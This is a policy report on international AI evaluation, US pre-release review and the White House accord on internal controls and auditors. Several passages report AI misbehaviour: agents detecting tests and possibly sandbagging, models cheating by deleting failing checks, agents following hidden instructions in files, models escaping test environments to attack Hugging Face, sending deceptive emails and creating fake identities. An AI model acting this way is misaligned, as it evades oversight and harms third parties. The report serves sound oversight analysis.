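The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in San Francisco in November 2024. It includes AI safety institutes and similar government offices from ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its *Mission statement* (2024) described the network as a way to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

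A year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. According to the UK technology department's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the new name reflected the group's changing priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the decision as part of a wider trend. The UK's institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

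Members want different things from the Network. The UK emphasises public trust, which it hopes will encourage people to adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". Governments with such different aims can probably agree more easily on how to measure a model than on how much danger is acceptable. The Network's narrower purpose may therefore have helped keep the US in it, but it leaves members without a shared task of deciding which results are unacceptable.

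China is not a member of the Network. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that the Network mainly covers the Global North and that a separate network for the Global South was due to be announced at the AI summit in New Delhi.

### One model, three scores

The Network's first exercise tested whether three institutes could get the same results on easy benchmarks. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes chose old benchmarks on which good models already scored highly because they wanted to learn about the testing process rather than the model.

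The US institute found that the model answered 96.4% of primary-school maths problems correctly, while the UK institute found 94.8% and Singapore's found 89.9%. The three teams exchanged code and read each other's transcripts. They traced the difference to the software that extracted the model's final answer and to limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

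A reading test, which included questions that had no answer in the text, produced a larger gap, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The institutes had simply given the model different amounts of help:

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples shown to the model | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Told to reason step by step | No | No | Yes |
| Instructions | Basic | Basic | Detailed |
| Score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

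If a framework had set a risk threshold at 80 on this test, the same model would have exceeded it in Washington but not in London or Singapore. The institutes therefore have to agree not only on a benchmark and a threshold but also on the test settings, or at least on how much effort to put into testing.

### Nine institutes test AI agents

The Network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Its third tested agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. All the members except the US took part in the third exercise, although the testers used a version of one benchmark that the US's CAISI had built.

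Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes put together 156 tasks, most from public benchmarks. The testers rewrote chatbot questions as instructions and gave the agents simulated tools, so that a harmful action would have no effect outside the test. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a third party. A few required the agent to notice a danger by itself, such as a password in one of the tweets a user asked it to post.

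The institutes then translated the tasks and tools from English into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests on two agents, a large model with closed weights (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). Two other models and staff at the institutes judged each agent's actions.

Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B about 23%. Pass rates reached about 99% in the previous exercise, which tested conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable, but the drop is large enough to suggest that models are less safe when they carry out tasks than in conversation.

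The pass rates are hard to interpret, partly because an agent could pass by being incompetent. In the tests for leaks of sensitive information, Model B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded from the transcripts that this was because the model was worse at following the hidden instructions and using the tools in Farsi, not because it was more careful. The team expects the model to become less safe in Farsi as its command of the language improves.

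The judges were another source of variation. Model C disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%, and both were more lenient than people in most languages. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human annotators failed it for starting, but some judge models passed it because it had not finished. People also disagreed with each other about what was harmful, for instance whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

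The UK led a separate set of hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office on two open-weight models, E and F. Each model made ten attempts at every task while the testers changed one setting at a time. Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on a task, from 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) to 5 million, brought almost no extra successes. The setting that mattered was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on the easier benchmark by about 39%, while Model F was much less affected. (The summary of findings swaps the two models' names, but the detailed results are clear.)

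On about half of that benchmark's 79 tasks, a given model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A tester who allows one attempt will therefore report much weaker hacking ability than one who allows ten and counts any success. The second method is closer to the real danger, since an attacker can usually try again. Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. A search of the transcripts found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, and this mistake alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

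The exercise shows that institutes with different languages and resources can run a common test, which is an achievement. It also shows that a common score is meaningful only if the institutes use the same definition of failure and the same number of attempts, have working equipment, and have someone read the transcripts.

### From joint tests to shared guidance

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, including that testers should decide in advance what they are measuring, publish enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also lists five questions that members had not settled, including what testers should keep secret and whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

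The Network's first full guidance followed in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a sensible answer to the problem that the reading test exposed. Testers should always score answers in the same way, but they may need to adapt their prompts to each model to find out the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do.

But the guidance covers only the easiest kind of test, the kind software can score automatically. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most questions specific to agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the interpretation of results. Many thresholds in company frameworks depend on these things. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for instance, depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help, which an automatically scored quiz can't establish.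 After a meeting in Seoul the same month, the members planned further guidance, particularly on agents.

### The UK institute's access to unreleased models

The joint exercises concern testing methods and give members no right to see a model before its release. The UK institute gets that access by agreement with individual developers and cannot compel a company to provide it. Even so, it tested two important models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, before their release in late 2024. It did so with its American counterpart, which had its own agreements with the companies.

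The two institutes published joint reports on both models, with scores for hacking, biology and software development. They were also able to publish findings unfavorable to the developer. In the Anthropic tests, the American team used publicly known tricks to get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. But both reports appeared after the models were already on sale, and the institutes called their findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. They did not say whether either model was safe enough to release, and the companies kept control of that decision.

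In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI summarises a proposal by Canada's institute that evaluators explain their aims and methods in full but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing this material could help attackers. It could also spoil the tests, because later models might learn the answers in training.

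These reasons do not apply to the name of the model or the fact that a test took place. Yet the Network identified the models in its agent tests only by letters, and during the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google refused for months to say whether the UK institute had tested the model. If outsiders do not know which models an institute has tested, or when, they cannot tell whether a model passed or was never checked.

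### What a test can't show

An institute with full access and freedom to publish everything would still face three scientific problems, and a legal duty to test would not remove them.

Testers have to draw out what a model can do, which they call elicitation, by trying different prompts, letting the model reason for longer, giving it better tools and allowing more attempts. They underestimate the model if they stop too early, but if they tune their methods too closely to one set of questions, they may get a high score that does not carry over to other tasks. The Network's guidance therefore suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

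A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester had little time. A developer that can choose its testers therefore has a reason to prefer less thorough ones. A shared threshold would need to specify a minimum testing effort as well as a score. The Network has not settled what testers with few resources should do first.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models can also recognise a test and underperform on it, which researchers call sandbagging. In the Network's agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases in English in which Model A appeared to know it was in a simulation, and at least five for Model B. One agent invented an identity and applied for a US social security number, while advising the user to run "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is unclear whether the agent would have done the same for a real criminal.

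These cases were easy to identify because the agents wrote down what they had detected. The Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this. Some models also inflate their scores by cheating. They look up benchmark answers online, find solution files left in the test environment, or delete the checks they are failing. A score can therefore be too low or too high, and testers may have to read thousands of transcripts to find out which.

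Finally, passing a test does not prove that a model is safe. If an agent refuses all 156 malicious requests in a test, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that it would comply with less than about 1.9% of such requests. This is because an agent that complied with 1.9% of them would still pass about one time in twenty (0.981^156 ≈ 0.05). If criminals sent 100,000 similar requests, up to about 1,900 could succeed.

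The calculation is generous because it assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of what criminals will try. Real attackers search for requests that work and share them. They can also give the model new tools after its release, so an agent that was too clumsy to be dangerous in the laboratory may become dangerous later. More test requests would lower the 1.9%, but they would not account for an attack that no tester had thought of.

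## Pre-release testing by the US government

The US government tests frontier models before their release under two voluntary arrangements. The first is a set of agreements between CAISI, the American AI safety institute, and individual companies. The second is a White House framework, in place since August 2026, under which the director of an intelligence agency decides which models qualify for review. This framework draws on expertise that civilian institutes lack, but the government had still not published it by mid-October.

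### Agreements with five companies

In the first agreements, announced on 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their public release (NIST, 2024). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that these memoranda of understanding were not legally binding. They still allowed the institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with its British counterpart later that year.

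These agreements outlasted the binding rule that accompanied them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump rescinded it on returning to office in January 2025. CAISI kept the memoranda and renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A voluntary agreement can therefore last longer than a binding rule made by executive order.

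On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *US to assess new AI models before their release*, an AFP report in The Star, attributed this change of policy to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company had declined to release it publicly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Those versions are useful because a model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it, and an attacker who steals the weights can train the refusals away.

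The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified two weaknesses in the 2024 agreements: they did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The new agreements cover more developers, but public reporting has worsened. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

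### The executive order, step by step

Trump had signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review of frontier models.

Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security first develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The benchmarks set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads the process. Its director makes the decision after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, among others.

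A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered, and may have no other way to find out. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether they meet classified criteria, and that the public cannot comment on those criteria, although it can usually comment on federal standards.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". A two-day review would also fit the order, and an earlier draft had a 90-day window. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have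 it from 1 September, and the public might get it in November.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The section also doesn't specify a response if the reviewers find a serious danger. Unlike a risk threshold in a company's safety framework, the government's threshold doesn't commit anyone to act and only identifies models that officials would like to see.

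### Export controls behind a voluntary review

The government also had other ways to stop a release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press reported that the directive required Anthropic to block every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers.

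The company had 90 minutes to do this, according to *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The directive relied on an export-control power that the government had never before used to control access to an AI model. The department later let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

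Other companies were more cautious that summer. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was restricting a new model at the administration's request (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Later in July, Google said it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. All these reviews took place before the new framework was ready.

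Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji similarly describes a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

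This is probably right about the largest American developers. Losing every customer within two hours is a large enough penalty to change the choice in the two-developer example. The threat gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with officials, and the order alone does not. But the threat can encourage careful testing only if companies know what would trigger it. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used to evaluate models, and questioned its grounds for the action against Anthropic.

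Commentators disagree about the remedy. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Anthropic episode shows that the voluntary approach is failing and that the country needs the kind of licensing body the order disclaims. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Both objections apply when the government can withdraw a model overnight without published rules.

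### A finished framework that stayed private

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but Semafor reported that they had not seen the final details. The three companies saw those details on 4 August at a White House meeting that also included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Officials told the guests that the text would stay private and that they planned a public event to promote it.

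The order classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, so observers had expected to read it. The official told Axios that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that neither condition is clearly defined. Companies should submit models when they are nearly ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration then review them in high-security environments, with detailed records of who gains access.

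*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open-weight models are exempt, citing three people familiar with the policy. The exemption only makes a difference for open-weight models powerful enough to need review, which their developers could not recall after release. Weaker models would fall below the threshold anyway, so the exemption is unnecessary if the reason for it is that open-weight models are not yet as capable as the best closed ones.

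Smaller developers complain that companies not briefed by officials may stay out of the arrangement because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Developers of open-weight models also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But exemption spares them a delay of up to a month, which could help them catch up with the leaders. Which effect is larger probably depends on the customer, since a hospital may care more about official approval than a start-up looking for a cheap model would.

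On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, which they argued Congress needs to write its own rules, but accepted that the government may have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, which leans conservative, and the consumer group Public Citizen, so the request did not come only from people who want more regulation.

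Protect Democracy had already requested the text on 7 August under freedom of information law, and sued four agencies on 1 September. It is asking for the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for giving anyone access to a model, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the four agencies, had replied by email that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). Limited resources may explain a slow search for records, but not why the White House decided against publishing a finished document. The White House gave no reason when Semafor asked.

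The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The lawsuit alleges that officials apply the framework to each new frontier release. Without a public list of reviewed models, outsiders cannot confirm this for any particular model, including Astra, which OpenAI released before the coalition sent its letter.

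### What allies would need

The case for withholding sensitive test material applies to the classified benchmarks too. The exact threshold should also be secret because a developer that knew it could tune its model to score just below it. The review procedure does not need to be secret. Another government could copy the length of the review, the protections for a company's secrets and the rules for choosing partners without seeing any test questions, but it would need the classified material to apply the same threshold. The US government might share that material with a few close intelligence allies, but an international standard would have to include more countries.

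Allied governments don't know whether they can take part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any of them could be trusted partners. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it would undermine the access the UK's AI Security Institute depends on.

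The UK institute still tested two of the same American models that July. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's hacking tests, including creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the result does not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. The institute published the finding, and other governments could use it, while CAISI had been told to pause its own public reports.

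Foreign developers have a further reason not to take part. Ropes & Gray notes that sending a model to an American signals intelligence agency for secret tests could raise security concerns in a developer's home country. A French company might reasonably wonder what else the NSA would learn from the model, and the French government might object even if the company did not. The June directive adds to the distrust because it treated all foreign users as a risk, including those in allied countries. According to the War on the Rocks article, unpredictable interruptions like this push other governments towards Chinese models.

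### Dangers the review may miss

The order bases its threshold on cyber ability alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below it, even if the model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon or tended to resist human control. The reported condition that a model must pose a "national security risk" could include biology, but without a definition outsiders cannot tell whether it does. CAISI's agreements partly fill this gap, since its 2024 tests with the UK went beyond hacking. But an ally relying on the new framework would still need another way to assess these dangers.

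The timing leaves a second gap. The government's 30-day review comes before a planned release to partners, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may never trigger one. Asking for models nearly ready to launch makes the problem worse, because a company may have used earlier versions internally for months. Nolan suggests the framework may also limit employees' access to a model during the review. That would reduce the danger for a few weeks, but would not cover earlier internal use or a model the company never submits.

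AI models can cause harm while their developer is still testing them internally. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy, the research groups METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 had taken part in the attack. One of the models involved was unreleased, so a review just before its release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

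The order allows a developer to approach the government while a model is still under development, so a cautious company could ask for help long before launch. But if a company doesn't ask, the order doesn't require it to report a model at any level of capability, and gives officials no right to inspect one. A separate accord that companies signed with the White House in September covers their internal controls.

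### Expertise, speed and a shared warning

The review still has advantages over a purely civilian one. NSA staff can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of how real attacks work, and may recognise a danger that a public benchmark would miss. They can also help a company fix the problems they find. Forlini reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the models returned to the market. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models makes the government a more attractive target for spies and hackers.

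Speed is another advantage. Officials completed the framework in 60 days, and the dispute over Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, from the directive to the end of the controls. Bills to require pre-release testing were still pending in Congress that summer. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a review that can start now is useful even if a law would be better. But much of the speed came from taking comments on the draft from a few companies instead of holding a public consultation.

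The best evidence for confidential cooperation came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

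Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in December 2026.

Secrecy was useful here because a full public account could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. The case also shows that rival companies will sometimes report a danger to the US government, and that the government will share a warning with an ally. But the companies found the weaknesses with models they had not released, and the order did not require them to tell anyone. The US briefing to Britain was also voluntary, and any government the US did not brief could rely only on the companies' public statement.

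## The White House accord and auditors hired by the companies

The government's pre-release review starts only when a developer submits a model, which may be months after the developer's staff began using it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to apply their own controls during that earlier period. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.

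More than 30 people attended the lunch where the companies agreed on the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were there, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft's missing signature matters more because the company develops its own models and, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. No foreign developer or government signed the accord.

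The terms came from one of the companies they apply to. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea while talking with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. He discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. A company that drafts its own rules in about a week is unlikely to include requirements it would find hard to meet.

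### Four layers of control

The accord is less than 400 words long. Each company agrees to set up internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.

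An internal team then checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator independently checks the same things. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team, the external auditor or evaluator, and the staff who run the controls.

The accord covers more than the government's review, which is also voluntary but concentrates on hacking ability shortly before release. The accord applies during training and includes biology and alignment. But it has no risk threshold and doesn't require a company to delay or withhold a model, whatever the auditor finds.

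The audit is also narrow. It checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company plans to review one in every thousand transcripts of its agents' work. An auditor who confirms that staff did this can give the company a clean report, even if a sample that small would miss most dangerous behaviour.

The companies chose governance, the part of risk management that they already knew how to do. In SaferAI's study of safety frameworks, the companies' best provisions scored highest in this area. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) observed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that these companies already took or had promised some of the steps in the accord. By the standard of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed for treaties, the accord is therefore shallow for Anthropic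 or OpenAI. It may be deeper for xAI, which had weakened its own promise on outside red teams.

The board committee looks like the strongest layer because it could overrule management, but its independence depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The phrase has no legal meaning, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking it. The French lawyer Eric Barbry, quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish a company that did not comply, but he also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. That seems right, because the signatories acknowledge in the text that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", and an obvious breach would give Congress a reason to do it.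 But Trump weakened the threat of legislation by promising on the day of the signing never to "stifle" the technology.

### Models that left their test environments

The promise to stop models breaking into other systems was a response to a series of incidents in 2026. Developers test hacking ability in closed environments that should keep a model away from the real internet, but in several cases the model got out. The most serious known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed an incident. New Vision adds Google to the list and notes that the victims included government agencies.

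These failures are evidence against relying on a company's own controls. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-scoring safety frameworks in SaferAI's study, and both lost control of models during tests that such frameworks require. Comparing them with other companies is not quite fair, though, because a developer that runs many hacking tests and reads the transcripts will have more accidents, and notice more of them, than one that hardly tests at all.

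Voluntary reporting worked better. The public knows about most of these cases because companies announced them, and a company that kept quiet might have gone unnoticed. The announcements also let other developers check their own environments for the same weakness.

But the companies chose when to report and how much to include. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had set aside staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper relied on company emails, in which executives called for faster testing. OpenAI had disclosed the attack, but outsiders learned about the decisions that preceded it only through a leak. An auditor with access to staff and internal messages might have found the warnings while there was still time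 to act on them.

Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI now faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and the European Commission has made inquiries of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Those consequences may be deserved, but companies that conceal incidents avoid them. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident by the same deadline, companies that disclose incidents would no longer be at a disadvantage.

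The US government has begun to move in that direction. After the accord, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. It told companies to report such behaviour and correct it at once. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

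They did not specify what would happen to a company that reported late. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a vice chair of the task force will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

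### The December deadlines

The accord itself had no dates. The six companies agreed some with the task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
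| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for the controls in place, and aim for an independent board committee to meet and check its compliance |

The dates make these commitments easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The last commitment, to hold the board meeting, is weaker than the others because the companies "aim to" do it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

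Each company will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the company and auditor must agree on the scope of the audit without knowing what standards it will use. The board committee is due to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. It will probably have no finished audit to read, and may be able to confirm little more than that the company has made the right appointments.

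No deadline applies to the audit itself. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report in 2028 and still have met every date in the table. The standards can also differ among the six companies, because the statement refers to "minimum internal standards". If each company writes its own, all six could receive favourable audits while meeting different levels of safety. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the reports, although the signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence.

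### Who may audit

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor but does not define the word. Its text allows a firm to help a developer design its safety controls and later audit them, an example Desai (2026) gives in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could also exclude its most worrying risks from the audit and then advertise the favourable result. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, and outside review of their work.

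Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from a rule that required accreditation. Another auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. That argument is also commercial, but the problem is real. Buyers who want only a certificate will choose the cheapest audit, so auditors who spend months looking for faults will lose those customers.

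The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where a court had required yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

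The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers from independent institutions repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

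Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), when 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

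The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew their true emissions.

In the earlier example of two developers, a developer gains 1 by skipping an assessment that costs 4. The particulate auditors reported 7 plants over the limit when 59 were, so they caught at most 12% of offenders. At that rate, the penalty for skipping an assessment would have to exceed 8.4 to deter developers, more than twice the cost of the assessment. If false reports fell by 80%, auditors would miss about 10 of the 59 offenders instead of 52, and a penalty of just over 1.2 would be enough. Better auditing therefore reduces the need for heavy penalties, which are hard to impose under a voluntary framework.

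### From smokestacks to AI models

The accord resembles the system that failed in Gujarat, and in some respects it is weaker:

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, trial | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The company |
| Who rechecks the work | No routine recheck | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Nobody named |
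| Who gets the report | The regulator | The regulator | A committee of the company's board |

The accord doesn't specify who may dismiss an auditor, so the power stays with the company. An auditor who expects to lose next year's contract after a critical report has the same reason to be lenient as one in Gujarat. For financial audits, American law addresses this by requiring a committee of independent directors at each listed company to hire and pay the auditor. The company must also disclose when it changes auditors and whether it disagreed with the departing one. The accord's board committee only oversees auditors and receives their reports. Letting the committee appoint auditors and publishing the reasons for any dismissal would both be small changes.

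The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect. An engineer can compare a probe reading from a chimney with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for a model's tendency to deceive its developer. Competent testers can also get different results from the same model, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes found with a reading test, so a mismatch between an audit and a recheck might reflect an honest difference in method. Paying auditors according to how well they match a second tester could encourage both to use the same easy tests.

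Randomly assigning auditors is also harder with six companies than with 473 plants. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and an evaluator may need months to understand how a company's systems work. Moving evaluators every year would make them more independent, but they would know less about the systems they evaluate. The Gujarat regulator could also punish a plant whose audit showed excess pollution. Honest AI audits sent to a board with no duty to act might change much less.

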